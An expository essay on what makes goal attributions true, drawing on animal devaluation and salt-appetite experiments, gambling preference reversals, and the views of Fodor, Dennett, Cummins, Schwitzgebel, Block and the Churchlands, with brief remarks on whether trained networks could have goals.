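Whether an action depends on a goal can also change over time, as it does in the rats. If planning can train habits, as Daw and colleagues suggest, some actions will exist because of a goal but no longer depend on it. Suppose Ana started buying gum to help her stop smoking, and years later still buys it every week without thinking. Her goal explains how the habit began but no longer guides what she does. The same could be true of a trained system if its training rewarded an action for its results but left it with a rule that doesn't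 depend on them.

These experiments support step 1 of the argument, that people have goals, more firmly than everyday examples can. After reading one sentence about gold, a participant stops pressing a key that she has pressed thousands of times. She must still know that the key brings gold in order to avoid it. So, at least in behaviour, the value of an outcome can change separately from the knowledge of how to get it. This is some evidence that the two are separable, but it does not show that the brain has a goal store, because an instruction is not the same as the replacement test.

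### The test for any system

Nothing in the logic of the test requires a rat or a person. An experimenter could put it to any system that acts:

1. Choose an action A and the outcome O that it supposedly serves. Choose a comparison action B with a different outcome.
2. Change what O is worth to the system, or change whether A produces O. Let the system learn of the change in some way other than by performing A.
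3. Check separately that the change has worked, for example by offering O directly.
4. Return the system to the original situation, withhold O, and measure how often it performs A and B.

The result is a difference of differences:

$$D = (A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}) - (B_{\text{before}} - B_{\text{after}})$$

In the shock experiment, D is 74 − 2 = 72 percentage points. A pure habit would give a D of about zero. The comparison with B matters because a system may become less active in general, which would reduce A whether or not A served a goal.

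A raw difference can mislead if the system rarely acted to begin with. Someone who pressed a key once every five seconds and then stopped completely has a smaller D than someone who went from three presses a second to two, even though only the first person adjusted fully. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that the statistics still classed some participants as insensitive when they had never pressed for the devalued item during the test. Dividing each drop by the starting rate corrects this.

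A large D is easier to interpret than a D near zero. A large D shows that the system's tendency to do A depends on O, though not whether the system wants O for its own sake or as a means to something else. A D near zero may indicate a habit, but it could also occur because the experimenter guessed the wrong outcome, the system still wanted O, or it never learned of the change. Step 3 rules out some of these possibilities, but it is the hardest step for a system without hunger or taste, such as a neural network, which cannot be fed until it is full. An experimenter can more easily change whether A produces O and tell the network about the change.

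## Motivation that changes with context

Outside the laboratory, how much people want something changes all the time, even when no experimenter intervenes. Food is less appealing after a meal, and Ana wants a cigarette more at a party than at her desk. If wants shift this much, it may be hard to say what goal a person has, so step 1 of the argument, that people have goals, needs a closer look.

### A lever that predicts salt

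Bodily needs produce some of the largest shifts in motivation. The review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes how warmth is more pleasant to someone who is cold, and how even seawater tastes good to an animal that lacks salt. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) asked whether a lack of salt also changes how an animal reacts to a sign that salt is coming.

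Researchers trained 12 rats with metal levers that came out of a cage wall. When one lever appeared, together with a sound, a tube then squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

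After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency, a condition these rats had never experienced. The next day the levers came out again, but no liquid followed. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more excitable.

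A stored value cannot explain this. Suppose that a rat stores one number for the salt lever, that training has brought the number to −1, and that each taste corrects it by a tenth of the surprise. To a rat that lacks salt, the salt water is now worth +1. The first taste would raise the stored number only to

$$-1 + 0.1 \times (1 - (-1)) = -0.8$$

and the number would not become positive until the seventh taste. The real rats approached the lever before they had tasted anything. Once their salt levels had recovered, they partly went back to avoiding it, although their most recent tastes of the strong salt water had been pleasant. A stored value would have been wrong both times.

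Planning of the usual kind does not explain it either. A rat could foresee that the lever brings salt water, but all its memories of that water were bad. Robinson and Berridge propose that the rat remembers the sensation of saltiness, and that its brain works out afresh what this sensation is worth in the body's present state. They use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which, if we leave out later rewards, amounts to

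$$\tilde{V} = r + \log \kappa$$

Here *r* is the learned value of the lever and κ represents the current state of the brain and body. In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. If the learned value is −2 and salt hunger raises κ to 20, the lever's value immediately becomes about +1.

However, a single κ for the whole animal should also have made the sugar lever more attractive, unless it was already as attractive as it could be. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, avoid this problem by assuming that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and weights each one by the animal's present need for it:

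$$V(x) = \sum_i m_i V_i(x)$$

The lever's value for reward *i* is *V*ᵢ, which is weighted by the present need for that reward, *m*ᵢ. If the weight on salt changes from −1 to +1, a lever that predicts only salt immediately changes from repulsive to attractive, while a lever that predicts only sugar is unaffected. The model implies that different dopamine cells should respond to different kinds of reward. Millidge and colleagues found some sign of this when they reanalysed recordings of 19 cells from one monkey, but they call the test preliminary.

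On this account, the injection changed what the rats wanted but not what they knew about the levers, which is close to what the replacement test requires. However, the drugs worked through the body's own signals of shortage, which are already connected to appetite, and there is no evidence that Ana's goal of giving up smoking has a dedicated hormone.

### Wants that lag behind the body

Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that in other experiments, rats that lacked salt for the first time did not work for it until they had tasted it in that state. A forum post, *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, discusses a similar result by Dickinson and Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then tested them when they were thirsty instead of hungry. Thirst made the rats press the lever more than they pulled the chain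 only if they had drunk sugar water while thirsty before.

In an experiment by Balleine, rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but they did not open the flap in front of the food. They acted as if they wanted food only while they were at the lever. One explanation is that the flap may have smelled of food. The post favours a different one, that the state of an animal's body easily affects its reactions to something about to happen, but the animal often has to learn how that state bears on something several steps away. It cites a later experiment in which experience mattered a little for almost immediate consequences and more for distant ones.

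Dickinson noticed something similar in himself. On holiday in Sicily he ate a watermelon, and that evening he drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to buy watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the stalls, and when he put some watermelon in his mouth he gagged. Someone who met him on the way would have been right to say that he wanted watermelon.

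### Choosing a bet and pricing it

A change in the question can be enough to change what people seem to want. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of imaginary bets, such as these:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 |
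| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 |

The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Across six pairs, they chose the safe bet about half the time but usually put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and priced the safe bet higher. Those who contradicted themselves had reported preferences as strong as everyone else's, so they were not just indifferent between the bets.

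Lichtenstein and Slovic think that someone who names a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually not far enough. They think that someone who chooses has no such starting point and can compare the bets feature by feature. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. Only prices were affected by the size of the possible win, and only choices by the size of the possible loss. Reversals were less common in that experiment, in which participants gave buying prices rather than selling prices.

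The effect persisted when 14 men played the bets for real winnings and could reconsider each answer twice. Six reversed their preference every time they chose a safe bet, and five did so sometimes. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same effect in Las Vegas, including with bets that lose money on average.

In the experiment with real winnings, the researchers also interviewed the men who had reversed. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, one man has chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times, but priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein proposes a series of trades. The man buys the long shot from her for 550 points, swaps it for the safe bet because he prefers that one, and sells her the safe bet for 401. He has lost 149 points and owns neither bet, and she could repeat the trades.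 He sees the problem at once but can't say which answer to change. He would be consistent if he priced the long shot at 399, but he thinks it is worth more than that, and he wouldn't be happier playing the long shot either. Of the 11 men interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about these trades, and two refused to change anything.

If people had a stored value for each bet, they should have used it to answer both questions and ranked the bets the same way. Hayden and Niv cite Lichtenstein and Slovic's proposal, based on such results, that people construct a preference when someone asks for it. Where people are consistent, the way they construct preferences may tend to produce the same answer.

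The earlier study by Palminteri and colleagues, in which people preferred an option that had lost them money to one that had won them some, also suggests that an option's appeal depends on what accompanied it. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, suggest that goals explain this kind of result. If people aim to pick the best option available, then picking it feels like a success even when it loses money. As evidence that the same items matter differently to people when their goal changes, they point to an experiment in which people decided faster between more valuable items when they had to choose the best one, but more slowly when they had to choose the worst.

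### Distance from a set point

If value depends so much on circumstances, something has to determine it afresh each time. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that a program that learns a video game receives its score from outside, but nothing in nature tells an animal how many points a drink of water is worth. They propose that the brain represents desired states, or set points, such as a certain level of water in the body. An outcome is then rewarding to the extent that it brings the animal closer to its set points. If δ is the distance from them, the reward for an action is

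$$R = \delta_{\text{before}} - \delta_{\text{after}}$$

Suppose an animal is 1 unit short of food and 3 units short of water. Its straight-line distance from its set points is √(1² + 3²) = 3.16. A unit of water reduces the distance to √(1² + 2²) = 2.24, so the reward is 0.93. A unit of food reduces it to 3, so the reward is only 0.16. Water is therefore worth nearly six times as much as food. After the animal has drunk two units, it is 1 unit short of each, and food and water are worth the same, even though the set points have not changed.

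This account fits the salt experiment well, since salt now brought the rats closer to the state their bodies needed. The thirsty rats that ignored the sugar water fit less easily. Juechems and Summerfield allow that an animal has to learn how things in the world change its inner state, which would explain why those rats needed experience. But the salt-deprived rats had never experienced salt relieving a shortage, so the brain's knowledge about salt must be innate.

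Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea from hunger and thirst to goals such as becoming a lawyer. A student with that goal can ask which action brings her closer to law school, without comparing every possible career at every step. Juechems and Summerfield also cite evidence that taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days when working longer would pay well.

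In one of the paper's experiments, participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned two units. People's choices depended about equally on how many animals they were offered and on which kind the zoo lacked, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much a choice restored the balance. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary and notes that both animals were ultimately worth money. The payment rule also rewarded balance, so people might have aimed for it without any set points of their own.

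Other behaviour does not fit the proposal. Animals go on eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and people stay at a party after they have done their social duty. Juechems and Summerfield accept that people do some things just because they like them. They also say they do not know how people acquire set points for things like climbing a mountain, but suspect the process is partly arbitrary.

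If they are right, the brain holds several goals as states and compares the present with them, which sounds like a goal store with many entries. That is plausible for water and salt. Under the proposal, Ana's goal can be described as a distance from being a non-smoker, but this does not show that her brain contains such a state.

### The same person in different situations

Personality psychologists have long known that people behave differently in different settings. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in the 1990s that this variation has a stable pattern. With colleagues, they analysed records of how children at a summer camp behaved when, for example, another child teased them or an adult warned them. Two children could be equally aggressive overall, yet one regularly became aggressive when adults warned him and the other when children teased him. Many of these patterns were fairly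 stable over the summer. Mischel and Shoda concluded that a description of someone's personality should include such "if-then" patterns as well as averages.

Ana has such a pattern. If she is at home in the evening, she chews gum, and if she is at a party with old friends, she may smoke. But an if-then pattern describes behaviour, and the same goal can produce different behaviour in different situations. A child who wants respect might fight when another child teases him and keep quiet when an adult warns him. To find out whether the goal changes between situations, one would have to change the outcome in both, as in a devaluation test.

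In 2014, Julie Huang and John Bargh made the stronger claim that a person's goals operate largely independently of each other. They argued that whichever goal is most active at the moment directs attention and judgement towards its own completion, sometimes against the person's wider interests. On their account, Ana would have lapsed because her wish to join in had become more active than her goal of quitting.

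Part of their evidence came from priming experiments, in which reading certain words supposedly activates a goal without the reader noticing. Many such effects have proved hard to reproduce. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues repeated two well-known experiments in which words about achievement had improved people's performance, and found no improvement in either. These failures weaken the claim that small cues can activate goals unnoticed, but not the more ordinary observation that one goal can crowd out another, which the earlier experiment on goal commitment also supports.

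### How people describe changing goals

In everyday life, people usually respond to such variation by adjusting the goals they attribute to someone, rather than concluding that nobody has goals. Sheldon and Ryan (2025) argue in *Beyond reductionism* that explaining human motivation requires knowing "what people are trying to do", and most people would agree.

People often attribute several goals at once. Ana wants to stop smoking and also wants to feel at ease with her old friends, and the two goals together explain her behavior at the party better than either does alone. People also attribute conditional goals, such as wanting salt when one's body lacks it, which describes the rats correctly on every day of the experiment. They may also describe a goal as weak. If Ana wants to quit, but not very badly, she will probably lapse whenever somebody offers her a cigarette, but she will still buy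 the gum if she passes a pharmacy.

These adjustments can go too far, because with enough goals and conditions one could make any behaviour look purposeful. Hayden and Niv argue that if an option's value may depend on whatever has just happened, value explains no more than a list of recent events and choices would. Likewise, "She wants to quit except at parties" is informative if it lets her friends predict whether she will smoke at the next party. If they have to add a new exception after every cigarette, the description no longer helps them predict when she will smoke.

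Sometimes, then, we should stop attributing the goal to someone. Failure alone is not a reason to do this, since someone who has tried to stop smoking twenty times clearly has the goal. We should do it when the supposed goal makes no difference to what she does, even in favourable conditions. Suppose Ana is rested and alone, has free nicotine gum in her bag that she knows works, and wants nothing more strongly that stands in the way. If she still smokes as usual, week after week, without trying anything else, she may wish that she didn't smoke, but she no longer has the goal of stopping.

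It matters when she stopped wanting to quit smoking. If she gave up trying in March, she still wanted to quit in February, and that is still why she bought the patches. But if she only ever wore a patch on days when she saw her doctor, she probably never wanted to quit and was trying to please the doctor.

An attribution can also be right in general and wrong in detail. The man in the interview wanted to win points, which explains why he took care over his answers and why losing 149 points bothered him. But he did not want the long shot more than the safe bet, or the reverse. He had considered both answers several times and stood by both, and they differed only because the question took a different form. Similarly, Ana's goal may leave open whether a cigar at her brother's wedding would count as smoking, and she may not decide until someone offers her one.

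## What makes a goal attribution true

Step 4 of the argument holds that whatever makes goal attributions to people true can be present in a network. To judge this step, we need to know what would make it true that, for example, Ana wants to stop smoking. Her friends can usually tell from what she does whether she wants to, but how they can tell is a different question.

The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that a process such as a salmon's return to its home stream has a goal because an evolved program inside the animal guides it to an endpoint. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that nobody can observe such a program, yet people judge reliably which processes have goals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, replies that Nagel's objection confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people find out that it is. Doctors recognized measles by its rash long before anyone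 knew that a virus causes it. Likewise, people's goals could be inside them even though we attribute goals without looking there.

### A state that means something and does something

Jerry Fodor defended a strong form of representationalism, most fully in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*. On his view, Ana wants to stop smoking if a state in her brain means that she stops smoking and works the way desires do. It has to combine with other states, such as the belief that patches help, and cause her to buy patches. *Does Semantics Run the Psyche* (2015), a critical essay on the book, calls this "semantic causation", since the state causes what it does because of what it means.

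It is hard to see how the meaning of a mental state could cause behavior, and Fodor used computers to explain it. The circuits in a pocket calculator respond only to the form of their signals, but the designers arranged them so that, when adding, the signals for 2 and 3 lead to the signal for 5. Fodor thought the brain does something similar with sentence-like states, which belong to what he called the language of thought. On this view, psychology can describe people in terms of what their states mean, while a lower-level theory describes how the form of one state causes the next.

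Fodor's main argument is that everyday psychology predicts behaviour too well to be false. In his example, a stranger phones him from Arizona and asks him to lecture there the following Tuesday. Once he agrees and names a flight, the stranger can predict when he will walk through an airport on the other side of the country. He thought the best explanation was that people have beliefs and desires, which cause behaviour in roughly the way we all suppose. He also argued that thoughts have reusable parts. Anyone who can want gum for herself and patches for a friend can also want patches for herself and gum for the friend, as we should expect if the brain builds wants from parts, the way sentences are built from words.

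Dennett (1981) had already granted much of this in *True Believers*. Engineers who try to make a system slightly more versatile often find that its inner complexity grows enormously. Yet the brain copes with an almost unlimited range of situations using a finite number of cells, and human language is the only model anyone has of something that does so much with so few parts. So Dennett expected some version of the language of thought to prove correct, but he denied that it had to.

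Critics usually object that Fodor requires too much to be explicitly represented. Ana wants not to be hit by a bus on her way to the pharmacy, but she has probably never had that thought, and it would be strange if her brain contained a sentence for each vehicle she wants to avoid. Some rules must also work without a sentence that expresses them. If a thinker needed an explicit rule for every step in her reasoning, she would need another rule to apply that one, and so on forever.

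Fodor accepted both points. He required a representation only when a thought or a want occurs and helps to cause something. The rules by which one thought leads to another can be built into the machinery, and Ana's wish to avoid buses may be no more than a readiness to form that wish when a bus appears. This makes his account more plausible and narrows down where to look for a representation. On his account, if Ana goes to the pharmacy in order to stop smoking, a state with that content must be helping to cause her action at the time. That state could share its cells with everything else she knows, provided that it is still one identifiable cause among others. Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought their small network could not have such states.

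### A pattern in what people do

Dennett begins by distinguishing three strategies people use to predict things. With the physical stance, we use an object's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. With the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as its designers intended, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. With the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

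The rules for the last of these are fairly definite. We attribute to the system belief in all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. We also attribute basic desires, such as those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and a desire for whatever it believes is the best means of satisfying them. More unusual beliefs and desires need a special explanation. We would need one if Ana wanted to catch lung disease, but not if she wanted to avoid it.

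Dennett claims that a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. It has a particular desire if the most predictive interpretation includes that desire. His definition does not mention inner states.

Dennett argues that a lectern does not have desires by this standard. The lectern stays where it is, as it would if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilized world and wanted to remain there. But attributing this belief and desire to it doesn't help us predict what it will do, because we already knew that it would not move and invented the desire to fit.

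But how useful a strategy is to us seems to depend on how clever we are. Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett by imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from the movements of people's particles, without needing to talk about desires. If desires are whatever helps limited minds predict, then relative to the Martians, people have no desires.

Dennett replies that the Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares in General Motors and still fail to notice that countless other movements, by him or someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. In the same way, a Martian could predict each movement of Ana's hands without noticing that buying patches and turning down an invitation are two ways of pursuing one end. Anyone can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it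 works is an objective matter.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes this idea of a pattern more exact. His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, so that the picture shows five black bars. A printer then gets some of the dots wrong at random. One can always describe the picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If a shorter description exists, such as the rule for the bars plus a list of exceptions, the picture contains a real pattern, whether or not anybody has found it.

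Information theory gives the cost of the exceptions. If a share *p* of the dots is wrong, the cheapest list of them takes about

$$900 \times \big(-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big)$$

bits. With 1% of the dots wrong, that is about 73 bits. With 25% wrong it is about 730 bits, so the rule still saves something, as long as it takes fewer than 170 bits to write down. With half of them wrong it is 900 bits, and the rule is a waste of space.

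A goal attribution can work like the rule for the bars. "Ana wants to stop smoking" summarizes a long list of purchases, refusals and changes of plan, and her lapses are like the wrongly printed dots. By this measure, the attribution can be true even if she often fails. It becomes empty roughly when describing the exceptions takes as much effort as describing what she does without mentioning the goal.

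The measure does not always favor one interpretation over all others. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who each have a detailed interpretation of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but their predictions differ in a few cases. Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones doesn't. Over the years, both predict her behavior much better than chance, and each attributes his failures to noise. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has found her real desires, even if she does kill herself, because Brown will have been wrong on other occasions.

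Donald Davidson, who developed a related view, thought this freedom was harmless. He compared two good interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which put different numbers on the same temperature. But switching scales never changes a prediction about whether water will freeze, whereas Brown and Jones make different predictions about what Ella will do. Dennett's comparison seems to fit the man who chose one bet and priced the other higher better than Davidson's does. Someone could describe him as wanting the safe bet more and being bad at setting prices, or as wanting the long shot more and being bad at choosing.

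### Whether a pattern can cause anything

Davidson also made what seems to be the best argument against treating goals as patterns, in a 1963 paper. The woman in the earlier example had two good reasons for going to her office and may have acted on only one. Davidson held that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. If goals are only patterns in behaviour, it is unclear what could make one of them the cause.

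Some interpretationists have made this problem harder for themselves. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote Dennett's sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no such things as beliefs and desires, although people cannot do without the words. If that were right, the explanation of Ana's shopping would be useful but not literally true.

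In his 1991 paper, Dennett insists that patterns have causal power. If a restaurant in New York and one in Tokyo both put up a "Free Lunch" sign in English, the sign in New York will draw a larger crowd. Knowing what passers-by will believe when they see the sign helps predict the size of the crowd much more than knowing the colour of the letters. Scientists find causes by changing one thing and watching another, and by that method the meaning of the sign is a cause of the crowd.

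This is a good answer for crowds, and for Ana's goal in general. If she were persuaded that smoking is harmless, she wouldn't buy the patches. It is less helpful when two goals fit equally well, as when Ana might be buying patches to quit or to please her doctor. An interpretationist can look at other occasions, such as weeks when she doesn't see the doctor. If both goals fit every occasion, including those that could have arisen but didn't, Dennett would say that nothing makes one of them the correct one. Fodor would say that one of two states in her brain caused her to buy the patches, whether or not anyone will ever know which. People's intuitions tend to agree with Fodor, but perhaps only because in real life some further occasion would nearly always distinguish the two goals.

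### The queen that comes out early

Dennett once heard a designer of chess programs criticize a rival's program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program amounted to an instruction to bring out the queen. The designer attributed a belief about what to do to the program, but could just as well have said that it wants its queen out.

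Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks where such a tendency could come from. He first sets aside the possibility that the program has a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances, which usually arise early. The running program would then construct the goal of moving the queen, even though that goal appears nowhere in the code. A representationalist could easily accept this case.

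Cummins's more interesting versions contain no such goal at any moment:

- The program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. Its scoring rewards aggressive moves, which suits the later stages of the game. Since few moves are aggressive at the start, the program gets to the queen too soon.
- The program tries to control the centre of the board with poor tactics. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the knights. The tendency then depends partly on how others play, much as directions like "two lefts, then a right" lead to a particular house only in a particular town.
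- The program contains the instruction to move the queen early and simply carries it out. Cummins compares this to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled but doesn't represent any rule about stretching.

Cummins holds that a system knows or believes something only if it has a representation of it, can use that representation as a premise in reasoning, and can revise it in light of evidence. The program's tendency to move the queen does not meet these conditions, though its record of where the pieces stand may, so he would not say that the program thinks it should bring the queen out. He accepts that the tendency helps explain how the program plays, but he criticizes Dennett for attributing beliefs without asking how they relate to what the system represents.

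Fodor's account seems to reject the queen goal and Dennett's to accept it, but the two may be closer than that. Okasha reports that for Nagel one mark of a goal-directed process was plasticity, the ability to reach the same end by different routes. If a pawn blocked the queen's way out, a player who wanted the queen out would move the pawn for that purpose. The program in Cummins's first version would not, because it moves the queen only when other moves score badly. If the game started with the queen already in the open, a player who wanted it there could attend to other things, but the program would still move it whenever no other move scored well.

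So "it wants its queen out" predicts the program's play in ordinary games but not in unusual ones, while "it moves its queen when no other move scores well" is nearly as short and predicts its play in both. The designer's remark was a handy summary of a habit, but an interpretationist who tests attributions in enough situations will drop the queen goal. The attribution "it wants to win" passes the same tests, since the program will find another way to checkmate if someone blocks the first.

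### Fitting a profile

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel developed a dispositional account of belief in the early 2000s and later extended it to other attitudes. On this account, each attitude has a stereotype of what someone with that attitude is inclined to do, feel and think, and to have the attitude is to fit the stereotype well enough. Someone who wants to stop smoking tends to buy patches and avoid temptation. She also tends to regret each cigarette, feel proud after a week without one, notice articles about nicotine, and assume when she books a hotel that she will want a non-smoking room. She could lack any one of these tendencies and still want to stop smoking.

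This resembles Dennett's view, but Schwitzgebel counts a private feeling as part of the attitude even if it never affects what anyone can observe. So Ana's regret would help make it true that she wants to quit even if it didn't help anyone predict her behavior.

The account works best for people who seem to only partly have a belief or goal. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised when a black student makes a clever remark. Schwitzgebel would describe how she fits the stereotype of someone who believes in equal intelligence and how she departs from it, and he thinks there is no further hidden fact about whether she believes it. Ana could be like this in her worst weeks, when she talks about quitting and feels bad about smoking but does very little about it.

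A common objection is that dispositions do not explain anything. To call a glass fragile is to say that it would break if dropped, which does not explain why it breaks. If wanting to quit partly consists in being inclined to buy patches, it seems empty to say that Ana bought them because she wanted to quit.

A dispositionalist can reply that the explanation is modest but still informative. It places the purchase in a larger pattern of dispositions, rules out alternatives such as her shopping for her father, and leads us to expect that she will regret her next cigarette. Her friends were not trying to explain what in her brain gives her these dispositions, which is a further question.

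For networks, it is hard to know which dispositions count. A network might match the parts of the profile that concern actions and reasoning, but nobody knows how to settle whether it could match the part about feelings. Schwitzgebel's account allows for partial fits, so a network might want something in some respects but not others.

### A machine that looks up every answer

Any account that starts from behaviour has to deal with a hypothetical machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. Programmers write down every sensible conversation of a certain length. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine looks for one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It seems like an intelligent partner to the person, but it only searches a list.

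Nobody could build Block's machine, which converses by looking up its replies in a store of possible conversations. If a person could choose from a thousand remarks at each turn, the machine would need to store 10³⁰ conversations to cover ten turns. Block claimed only that such a machine is possible in principle and would not be intelligent. How a system produces its behaviour therefore seems to matter, as well as what the behaviour is.

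The same method works for goals. A body that looks like Ana's could be controlled by a table that lists its next movement for every course her life could take. The body buys patches, switches to gum after reading that it works better, and smokes at the party. It would also pass the devaluation test, because the table covers the case in which someone makes the outcome worthless. Fodor can say that this body has no goals, because the table has separate entries for the pharmacy and the party, and nothing that means "stop smoking" affects what the body does in both places. Dennett's definition seems to imply that the body wants to give up cigarettes as much as Ana does.

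Block has a more general objection to defining minds by behaviour: we already assume a mind when we use words for behaviour such as "throwing". The same movements might be throwing if they have one mental cause and a dance to shake off ants if they have another. Saying that a machine tends to give sensible answers likewise uses one mental idea to define another. Dennett could accept this, since he never claimed to define desires in terms of bare movements.

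In *True Believers*, Dennett answers the machine objection by imagining improvements to a thermostat, which could be connected to a water tank or a train as easily as to a boiler. He gives it eyes to see people shiver, ears to hear complaints, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the range of surroundings in which the device would work, until its inner states can hardly be about anything except the temperature of that room. He concludes that anything that behaves as flexibly as a person must have a rich internal organization, because a simple list that produced the same behavior would be too large to fit in the universe.

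That argument is convincing for every system we are likely to meet. But it shows only that inner organization reliably accompanies the right behaviour, and Block asked whether that organization is part of having a goal. An interpretationist might add the requirement that the system itself uses the pattern. Block's table doesn't, just as the list of all 900 dots contains the bars but doesn't use the rule for them. A trained network falls in between. It has far too few parameters to hold a table of all conversations, though it may well have memorized parts of its training material.

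### Goals that only seem to be there

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland think that statements about beliefs and desires are false. In a 1981 paper, Paul Churchland treated everyday psychology as a theory like any other and judged it inadequate. It explains little about sleep, mental illness, memory or how people catch a ball, and in his view it has barely improved since the ancient Greeks. He expected neuroscience to replace it, as chemistry replaced phlogiston.

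Churchland suggested that a sentence about what someone believes or wants is roughly like a shadow of her brain state, because it keeps one dimension and loses the rest. Dennett likes this idea and thinks much of the apparent sharpness of beliefs and desires comes from words. *True Believers* gives the example of someone who orders baked beans and would be annoyed if the waiter asked how many. But people often have to express their desires more precisely than they feel them, and then they have a reason to stick to what they said. Ana, for example, may have had only a vague wish to smoke less until she told her friends that she was quitting.

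A well-known reply to the Churchlands is that eliminativists refute themselves, because they evidently believe their theory and want others to accept it. This reply assumes what it is supposed to prove. Paul Churchland compared it to arguing that anyone who denies that living things contain a vital spirit must be dead, and so cannot be making a point.

Dennett's objection is harder to dismiss. Even Churchland admired the predictive power of everyday psychology. Neuroscience will no doubt predict some things that everyday psychology misses, but a description of Ana's billions of nerve cells would be too unwieldy to use. To replace talk of goals, neuroscientists would need a description that is more accurate and nearly as short, and Dennett thought they were unlikely to find one. A defender of the Churchlands could answer that a convenient theory can still be false. Astronomers, for example,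 can find Jupiter with a sky map that puts the earth at the centre.

Projectivists hold that people project goals onto the world. Okasha, discussing living things in general, distinguishes two versions of this view. In the first, goal talk is a human bias that scientists should drop, while in the second it is useful although not literally true. For example, biologists say that female rats kill malformed offspring because they know the offspring will die and don't want to waste resources on them. This explanation may be a good guide to why the behaviour evolved even if no rat has had such a thought.

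Okasha observes that Mayr and Nagel both assumed they knew which processes have goals, and tested their definitions against those assumptions. But a marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom from many starting points and returns if someone pushes it, so Nagel had to add a condition to exclude it. If a definition needs an extra condition to match our intuitions about what has a goal, we may be relying mostly on those intuitions to decide.

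McGregor and Chrisley (2020) argue for the other side in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*. They imagine a scientist who understands physics but has no concept of goals or beliefs. In her experiment, a ball rolls down a rough slope and drops out of one of two chutes 10 centimetres apart. A small blob sits on the floor below. The ball always drops within five seconds, and by then, in more than 90% of trials, the blob is directly under the correct chute. The blob never moves faster than a certain speed.

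Suppose that this speed is 2 centimetres per second, and that a line on the floor runs midway between the chutes, 5 centimetres from each. The scientist knows that the ball will come out on the left, and she wants to predict where the blob will be after three seconds. It will probably be under the left chute two seconds after that. If so, it can be at most 4 centimetres from the chute at three seconds, so it must be on the left of the line. She has predicted what the blob does next from where it will end up, which is how we reason about someone with a goal. In a later version of the experiment, McGregor and Chrisley add facts about what can influence the blob. The scientist then predicts better if she asks where the blob would go if the world were a certain way, even when it is not that way. That supposed state of the world plays the role of a belief.

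The argument is quite effective against the idea that goals are a human bias, because a scientist with no human habits of thought ends up with something like them. It is weaker against the idea that goals are a useful fiction, because she could reason the same way about a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, and few people think the marble wants to be there.

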